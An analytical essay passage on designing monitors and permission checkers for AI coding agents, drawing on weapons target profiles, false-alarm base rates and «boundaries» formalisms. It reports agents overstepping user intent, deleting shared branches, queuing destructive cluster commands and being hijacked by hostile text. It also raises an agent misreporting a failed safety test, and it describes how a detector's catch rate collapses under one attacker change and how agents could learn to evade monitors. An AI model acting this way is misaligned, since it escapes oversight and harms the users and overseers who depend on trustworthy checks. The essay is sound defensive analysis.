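The safeguards also made the model harder to measure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent. The article argues that neither kind of score would establish how good the model is, since a test without the safeguards would measure a version the public cannot use.

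In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the constitution to allow more harmless uses, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. It reports that biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model fell by about 85 per cent in testing. It gives no figure for missed threats, but says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

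Part of such an improvement can come from changing what counts as a threat. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the next version, reports about 60 per cent fewer interventions by the cybersecurity safeguards in each coding session. Some of that drop comes from a decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, which the safeguards had blocked under the old definition, and did not require the classifier to get better at telling attackers from defenders.

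OpenAI also chose to start with a broad definition. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that can stop an answer while the model is producing it. The cybersecurity safeguards on the largest GPT-5.6 model block roughly ten times as much "potentially harmful activity" as those on earlier models. This figure includes both real attacks and harmless work that resembles them, so it does not show how much safer the new safeguards are. OpenAI expects some harmless users to be blocked and lets them retry on a less capable model.

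Users can report a false alarm only if they know about it. Anthropic at first made one group of Fable 5's safeguards invisible to users, because this let it target them more narrowly and release them sooner. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, the company called this "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and promised that users would see every fallback.

### Checking what an agent is about to do

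A coding agent can delete files, publish data or shut down servers, so its developers originally had it ask the user before most actions. Users soon stopped reading the requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now has an "auto mode" in which a second AI model decides whether each risky action may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines a threat in unusual detail.

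Reading files and editing the current project need no check. For most other actions, the checker applies more than twenty rules against behavior such as destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security and bypassing review. Narrow exceptions allow routine steps, such as installing software that the project already lists. A trust boundary defines which systems count as the user's own, and by default it includes only the project's code repository. The rules correspond to a weapon's target profile, and the exceptions and the boundary correspond to the limits around that profile.

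The checker must also decide whether the user authorised the action, which a Phalanx gun never has to do. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of the code), and the agent deleted branches on a shared server. The same deletion would have been fine if the user had meant those branches.

When the checker blocks an action, it returns a reason and the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person. A false block therefore usually results in one retry, which is a much smaller loss than an interceptor or an aircraft.

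In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the checker blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. In a test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be about 8 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

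As with Patriot, the share of false blocks depends on how common dangerous actions are. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the checker would stop about eight of them and block about 40 harmless ones, so roughly five in six blocks would be false.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar checker called Auto-review. It examines only actions that would take the agent outside its sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and that would otherwise need a person's approval. OpenAI's documentation says Auto-review changes who reviews these actions without giving the agent more permissions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720. The agent found another way after four of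 the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

With an approval rate of 99 per cent, Auto-review rarely interrupts anyone, but that rate does not measure how often its decisions are right. It caught 90.3 per cent of artificial examples in which agents overstepped their instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee security and cannot be relied on to catch a model that is hiding its intentions.

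Human reviewers may be worse than an automated guard at stopping dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This fits what Hawley found in Patriot crews, who stopped checking a display that was nearly always right. But the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files were at risk.

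Anthropic has since added "hard denies", actions that the checker should never approve in auto mode, even if the user asks. One is sending secrets outside the company. The checker also looks up whether the destination of a code upload is public or private, because the same upload can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes.

### When nobody has written down the limits

An independent test found much higher error rates. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. An answer key listed what each agent was allowed to change. The agents' permission checkers approved between 54 and 93 per cent of the actions that went beyond what was allowed.

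Most of these errors came from missing information more than from poor judgement. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so a careful person with the same information could not have known it either. For example, a request might ask the agent to delete old files from an experiment, while the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files.

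Yang and colleagues then added to each request a sentence stating which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could touch, and had the checkers judge the same actions again. The first column differs slightly from the original run because the checkers do not always give the same answer twice.

| Checker | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Falsely blocked, original request | Falsely blocked, limits stated |
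|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Adding the sentence reduced both kinds of error, as a better sensor would. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, none attempted a forbidden action. However, the researchers took the sentences from the answer key, so the stated limits were complete and correct. Limits that a busy user writes would probably help less.

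Stating the limits does not help if the checker cannot determine what an action affects. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the job's owner appears in the output of an earlier command. The Claude Code and Qwen Code checkers do not read such output. Anthropic left it out because it can contain hostile instructions. In a separate comparison across several models, checkers given the limits missed 60 per cent of forbidden job cancellations without this output and 4 per cent with it.

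Codex had a different weakness. A mild result on one of the two conditions in its definition could outweigh a clear failure on the other. In one run, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and medium risk, then approved 16 of them, usually because the damage would be small or reversible.

A stronger model did not solve the problem. With Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code's checker, misses fell from 10 in 24 to 1 in 24. But the model refused to give a verdict in all 197 cases that reached the checker's second stage, and Claude Code blocks any action that lacks a verdict. The drop in misses came from this rule, which is the same kind of rule that treats a silent transponder as hostile, and not from better detection. On another set of tasks, the checker blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions, up from 23.

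### Departures from normal activity

Network defence can define a threat as unusual activity, without describing any particular attack. Older security software looks for known signs, such as the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, much as some weapons compare a radar signature with a library of known ones. Anomaly detection instead builds a statistical picture of normal activity, including when and from where each account logs in and how much data it moves, then scores new activity by how unusual it is. If the score passes a threshold, the defence may lock the account or cut the machine off from the network before a person has reviewed the activity.

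A definition based on unusual behaviour can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, which a list of known signs cannot. But it measures how rare behaviour is rather than how harmful, so the software may flag an accountant who downloads a year of records for an audit and miss an intruder who was already active when it learned what was normal. What counts as unusual also changes as the organisation changes, so a merger or a move to working from home can make thousands of harmless people unusual at once.

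In a hypothetical example, a company has 10,000 accounts, and its defence locks the most unusual 0.1 per cent, or 10 accounts, each day. If a real intruder takes over one account every 100 days and the defence always catches it, 999 of every 1,000 lockouts hit a legitimate user. The harm from each mistake depends on what the defence isolates. An accountant who is locked out may lose a morning's work, while cutting off the server that checks everyone's password could stop the whole company from logging in.

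## Writing a threat definition for a general AI guardian

Suppose a company has 2,000 AI agents working in its computer systems. They write code, answer customers and pay invoices, and together they take a million actions a day. The company wants a guardian that checks each action before it happens and can pause the agent. The table gives a threat definition the company might write. The last column shows whether somebody has argued for each rule in AI systems or the rule is inferred from the weapons record.

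| Part | The company's rule | Support for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Defended asset | Customer data, payments, backups, secret keys, outside systems the agents can reach, and the guardian's own logs and settings | Argued in part by Anthropic |
| Observable signs | An agent is about to destroy data it did not create, send protected data to an unapproved destination, use a password meant for another task, or weaken logging or permissions | Argued by Anthropic |
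| Exclusions | A current work order from the system's owner that names the action, except that no order can permit sending out secret keys | Work orders are an inference; Anthropic argues for the exception |
| Place and duration | Live systems only, for 90 days, with a new test whenever the agents get a new tool | Inference |
| Who can stop it | The duty engineer can release any agent, and two named managers can switch the guardian off | Inference, though the Etzionis argued for an off switch |
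| End of the threat | Someone has cancelled the agent's pending commands and replaced any exposed password | Inference |
| Harm from its own action | The guardian may only pause an agent, before an action starts, and needs a person's approval after 50 pauses in ten minutes | Inference |
| Testing | Real harmless work, near-misses, equipment faults, and attacks the developers have not seen | Argued in part by Anthropic |

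### What to protect and what to look for

"The company" would be too vague as a defended asset, because almost any mistake harms a company a little. A list of the company's own systems is easier to check, but an agent could then attack another firm's server without threatening anything on the list. A Phalanx gun has a similar gap, since it may ignore a missile heading for a neighbouring ship. The guardian's logs and settings belong on the list because protecting everything else depends on them, just as a Patriot battery depends on its radar. The permission checker in Anthropic's coding agent similarly blocks attempts to disable logging or change the agent's own permissions.

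The company's rule has four separate signs. A single rule against "suspicious" actions could be as broad as the Patriot criteria that a Tornado jet matched while descending to its base. None of the signs refers to motive. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it goes further than the user wanted, it misjudges what the action will affect, hostile text has hijacked it, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. All four call for blocking the action, so the checker does not have to work out which one applies.

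The signs describe an action's effects because the wording of a command can hide what it does. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, Anthropic's checker judges what the script would do. The checker never receives the agent's explanations, because an agent could wrongly claim that the user had already agreed.

Some legitimate work also matches the signs, such as deleting an old customer table at an engineer's request. A work order can exempt that action until a set date, but the guardian has to distinguish a missing order from a failure of the work-order system. On USS Gettysburg, faulty IFF helped make friendly jets appear as unknown. Similarly, if the company's work-order system stopped responding, every authorised deletion would look unauthorised, and the guardian should report one system fault instead of hundreds of threats.

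Article 36 suggests that commanders should not count on a weapon's exclusions when they estimate how much harm an attack might do. By the same reasoning, the company should limit the guardian's powers on the assumption that some work orders will be missing or wrong.

### When the guardian is on and who can stop it

The 90-day limit follows from another argument by Article 36, that a commander's judgement must be recent enough for its assumptions to hold. A company's software can change much faster than the traffic around a ship. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, simulated such a change by hiding the names of tools from detectors that had learned to recognise them. When they hid every name, one detector's false alarm rate rose from 4.5 to 74 per cent. Therefore, when the company gives its agents a new tool, a person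 should approve risky uses of that tool until someone has tested the guardian with it.

Everyone who relies on the guardian also has to know whether it is on. An officer on INS Hanit switched off some of the ship's defences without telling the captain. The company could require the duty engineer to acknowledge every mode change.

The duty engineer can undo a pause, much as Iron Dome's operators saved an Israeli F-15 in 2021 by ordering an interceptor to destroy itself. This works only if someone is there to do it. On USS Stark, for example, the gun's operator had left the room. If the engineer does not answer within ten minutes, the guardian should call someone else while the agent stays paused. When Anthropic's coding agent is working where it cannot ask a person, it ends the run after repeated blocks.

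### After the pause

Pausing an agent does not always remove the danger, because commands it has already queued can still run. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to stop processes on about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. The checker caught the commands before they ran. If a guardian paused such an agent only after the queue had accepted the deletions, the company's rule would require someone to cancel them.

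A guardian can also keep responding to a threat that is over, as El Paso's gun apparently did when it fired again at a falling drone. If a program automatically resends a blocked command 100 times, the guardian should count the attempts as one incident, not as a growing attack.

Pausing an agent can itself do damage. Stopping one halfway through moving a database could leave two incomplete copies, so the guardian has to act before the move starts. The limit of 50 pauses in ten minutes gives the company a chance to intervene if the guardian is faulty, much as people could intervene after each Patriot shootdown before the system fired again.

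### Testing it on ordinary work

The Pentagon's testing office wanted friendly aircraft in Patriot trials, and the company likewise needs to test its guardian on harmless work. This test is far easier to run, because the guardian can check real traffic with its ability to pause actions switched off, while people review everything it would have stopped. If it checks about 300,000 harmless actions without a false alarm, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the false alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000. The company's agents take that many actions in just over seven hours.

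To measure missed threats, testers have to plant attacks, preferably ones the developers have never seen. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, showed Anthropic some attacks that had beaten its checker and withheld others. After Anthropic strengthened the checker, it caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught.

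The planted attacks should also come from more than one source. Abbasi and colleagues found that detectors trained on one collection of agent sessions did no better than chance on another. One detector was almost perfect on its own collection, apparently because it had learned how the data were generated. For example, the text "2026" appeared in 74 per cent of the harmless training sessions but in under 5 per cent of the attacked ones.

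### Nearly all the alarms will be false

Suppose that 10 of the million actions each day are harmful. The guardian catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest:

real alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

share of alarms that are real = 9.5 / (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

The next table shows how the result changes with the guardian's accuracy.

| Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
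|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 100 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.001% | 10 | 49% |

Catching every harmful action would barely improve the share of alarms that are real, because almost all the alarms come from harmless work. To make half the alarms real, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate about a hundredfold.

Axelsson made this argument about computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). His hypothetical network had a million log entries and two break-ins a day. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2 per cent of alarms would be real, and he expected the security officer to stop caring about the alarms. He did not expect the problem to ease, because faster computers would produce more log entries without a matching rise in break-ins.

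Detectors tested on AI agents also raised mostly false alarms, even when attacks were much more common than in the invented company. When 2 per cent of sessions contained an attack, a detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested raised about 12 false alarms for every real one. Only 3.9 per cent of its alarms would be real if all the harmless sessions resembled attacks, compared with 11.7 per cent if they were all ordinary. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) calculates that 6 per cent of another detector's alarms would be real if 1 per cent of runs failed.

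*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends setting the threshold by how many alarms the staff can handle. At five minutes each, the company's 1,010 daily alarms would take 84 hours to check, which is more than ten people could do in a working day. Two people could check about 190 a day. The company could raise the threshold until the guardian produced only that many alarms, but the guardian would then probably miss more harmful actions.

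The comparison used earlier for Iron Dome, p × L > C, shows what the guardian can reasonably do before anyone has checked the alarm. The chance that an alarm is real (p) is about 0.0094, so the loss prevented (L) must be more than 106 times the cost of acting (C). A short pause that wastes $2 of work is justified if the harmful action would cost more than about $210. Deleting an agent's work, at a cost of $2,000, is justified only if it prevents a loss of more than about $210,000.

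The guardian's automatic responses should therefore be reversible and cause little loss. It can pause an agent, hold an outgoing message or copy a file before it is deleted. Erasing an agent's work or accusing an employee of theft should wait until a person has looked at the evidence. Reversibility alone is not enough, because pausing the whole payment system for an hour could be very expensive even if every payment later went through. This conclusion is an inference from the sum, though it fits Anthropic's argument about easy retries.

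A second check that confirmed 90 per cent of the real alarms and only 1 per cent of the false ones would leave about 9 real and 10 false alarms each day. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, which was not true of the Patriot units that all mistook the same F/A-18 for a missile. Anthropic's checker has a quick first stage and a slower second one that reads the same information. The second stage reduced wrongly blocked actions from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

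### Where the comparison with weapons fails

A missile has to approach a ship to damage it. Some harm inside a computer system also requires a step that the attacker cannot avoid, such as moving stolen data out or deleting files. But before that step, an agent about to steal a customer list reads it in the same way as an agent preparing a sales report. Deception and subtle sabotage may never produce a distinctive sign, because a lie in a report looks like any other sentence and a deliberate fault in a program can look exactly like a mistake.

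An adversary can also study the definition and adapt to it. When Abbasi and colleagues made one simple change to text that an attacker controls, a detector's catch rate fell from 77 to 3 per cent. They did not test whether the altered attacks would still work. Of the 11 published evaluations they reviewed, only one had tested attackers who adapt. Keeping the wording secret would help only a little, because an agent can learn by seeing which of its actions the guardian blocks.

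In other ways a general guardian has an easier job than a gun. It can hold an action while it waits for more information, whereas a gun cannot hold a missile. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every alarm is too costly when attackers are rare, and proposes "waiting-time policies" instead. If each of the company's 1,010 daily alarms paused an agent for ten minutes, the agents would lose 168 of their 48,000 working hours, or 0.35 per cent. However, some threats need an immediate response, such as a malicious program already spreading between machines.

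The guardian can also look up a file's owner and ask the employee who assigned the task what they intended. The answer is useful only if the employee thinks about the question. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent rejected 3 per cent of requests to approve a single action but 39 per cent of the plans it showed them. Asking about a whole plan might get more careful answers, although part of the difference may be that a plan contains more to disagree with.

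These differences weaken the case for copying a weapon's target profile, which has to be simple enough to apply in seconds, but not the case for copying the limits on the weapon's use. A guardian that can be fooled by clever wording needs restrictions on what it can do, where and for how long at least as much as a gun does.

### Lists of forbidden events

The company's four signs could be a fixed list, the judgement of a capable AI model, or a description of boundaries that agents must not cross. Anyone can read a short list and test each item, and an agent cannot argue with it. Axelsson gives another reason to keep the list narrow. Making a pattern more general to catch more variations causes more false alarms, and designers should avoid any rule that harmless activity has even a remote chance of triggering.

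The main objection is that nobody can list every harmful event in advance. Anthropic says of its own list of overly broad permissions that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". Long lists can also raise alarms too early. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested 847 rules on records of coding agents, some of which began to do harm partway through a task. The rules flagged 86 per cent of the harmful runs, but more than three-quarters of the alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. In the harmful runs they flagged, the rules raised the alarm within three steps of the first harmful step no more often than random timing would have.

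Felicia and colleagues conclude that such rules are unsuitable for supervising agents as they work. Their result is strong evidence against matching patterns in the text of commands, though AI models wrote the records and real ones are messier. It is weaker evidence against a short list of outcomes, such as "the last backup is about to disappear". A defender of lists can also reply that a list does not have to be complete if something else covers the remaining cases. Anthropic, for example, lists a few actions that its checker should never approve and has a model judge the rest.

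### Judgement by a capable model

A capable model can recognise a harmful action that nobody thought to list, and can consider what the user asked for. The best evidence comes from AlignmentCheck, a Meta prompt that has a general-purpose model judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. Abbasi and colleagues tested it on the collection of sessions on which the detectors trained elsewhere had failed. Given one hijacked and one normal session, it rated the hijacked one more suspicious about 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for the trained detectors. Meta had tested the prompt on the same collection, so the result may somewhat overstate how well it works.

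The main objection is that nobody can say in advance what the model will treat as a threat. Article 36 wants commanders to know everything that matches their system's definition, and the company could not know this. Good ranking also does not prevent false alarms. If 2 per cent of sessions contained an attack, fewer than 10 per cent of AlignmentCheck's alarms would be real with an open model from Meta. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, 32 per cent would be real on the same collection, but 5 per cent on another.

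Supporters can reply that a company does not need to predict every judgement if each mistake causes only a short pause. The company can also sample the model's decisions on real traffic, as in the test with pauses switched off. This reply is good only for minor, reversible responses. Anthropic says its checker should not replace careful human review of changes to high-stakes systems.

### Crossing a protected boundary

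A third approach defines a threat by what it crosses. Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* gives a mathematical definition of the boundary around a living system, which could be a cell, a person or a whole nation. Critch divides the world into the inside of the system (V), everything outside it (E), and a boundary between them. The boundary has a passive part (P), through which the system perceives the outside, and an active part (A), through which it acts. The amount of influence that bypasses the boundary on its way in, which Critch calls infiltration, can be written for one step in time as

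infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

where V′ and A′ are the inside and the active boundary a moment later. I stands for conditional mutual information, which here measures how much the outside reveals about the system's next state to someone who already knows the inside and the boundary. If the outside influences the system only through its perceptions, infiltration is zero. Exfiltration is the same idea in the other direction, when information about the inside gets out other than through the system's actions.

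Critch writes about living systems, so applying the definition to the company's computers is an inference. The payroll database could be the inside and its official interface the boundary. An agent that changes a salary through the interface acts through P. If it edits the files on the disk directly, the database changes in a way that activity at the interface doesn't account for, and infiltration is above zero. The definition doesn't require a list of attack methods or a guess about motive, so for some kinds of harm, a guardian might treat a boundary crossing as an active protection system treats an approaching missile. Software boundaries are also easier to find than most, because access permissions already mark many of them.

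David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, wants to use boundaries in a much larger safety plan for advanced AI. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he says his goal is to formalise rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy or excluding them from cooperation. The plan relies on a 2022 hypothesis, quoted in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, that people can write down an understandable set of conditions for judging an AI system's plans. Meeting the conditions would make a catastrophe for humanity unlikely, and nobody would have to specify all human values.

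The main objection is that crossing a boundary and doing harm are different things. A surgeon cuts through a patient's skin to remove a tumour, and Dalrymple himself notes that an overzealous protector of boundaries could block the operation. Harm can also arrive through a permitted channel. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* points out that it helps little to know an attacker can reach you only through the proper inputs. A lie reaches a person through the eyes and ears, where information is supposed to enter. Some harm crosses no boundary. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes Dalrymple as accepting that boundaries would probably not protect people from cancer, which develops inside them, though they could help against violence and pandemics. Its author doubts that any finite set of rules could be enough.

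Critch replies to the surgeon problem with an example of two single-celled organisms that exchange DNA. If each opens its boundary by its own decision process, the exchange crosses their boundaries without violating them. In the same way, a surgeon would not violate the boundary of a patient who had consented, and an agent with a work order would not violate the boundary of a database whose owner had let it in. Dalrymple thinks rules for such openings would be better than his current version, but he does not yet know how to write them mathematically. He also agrees that boundaries are not enough and that other rules would have to cover things like clean air and water.

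Consent is a weaker safeguard against deception, because a person who opens a boundary after being lied to has still, in a sense, decided to open it. The company has the same problem, since an agent could get a valid work order by giving the database's owner a false reason for the change.

The company can combine three approaches. Access permissions can show which boundaries an action would cross, a model can judge whether the owner authorised the crossing, and a short list can name the actions that are forbidden even with authorisation. Anthropic's checker already combines rough versions of all three. But an agent that reports a failed safety test as passed would cross no boundary and break none of the company's four rules. A model might catch the lie if it could read the test result, but Anthropic's checker could not catch it because it does not read command output.
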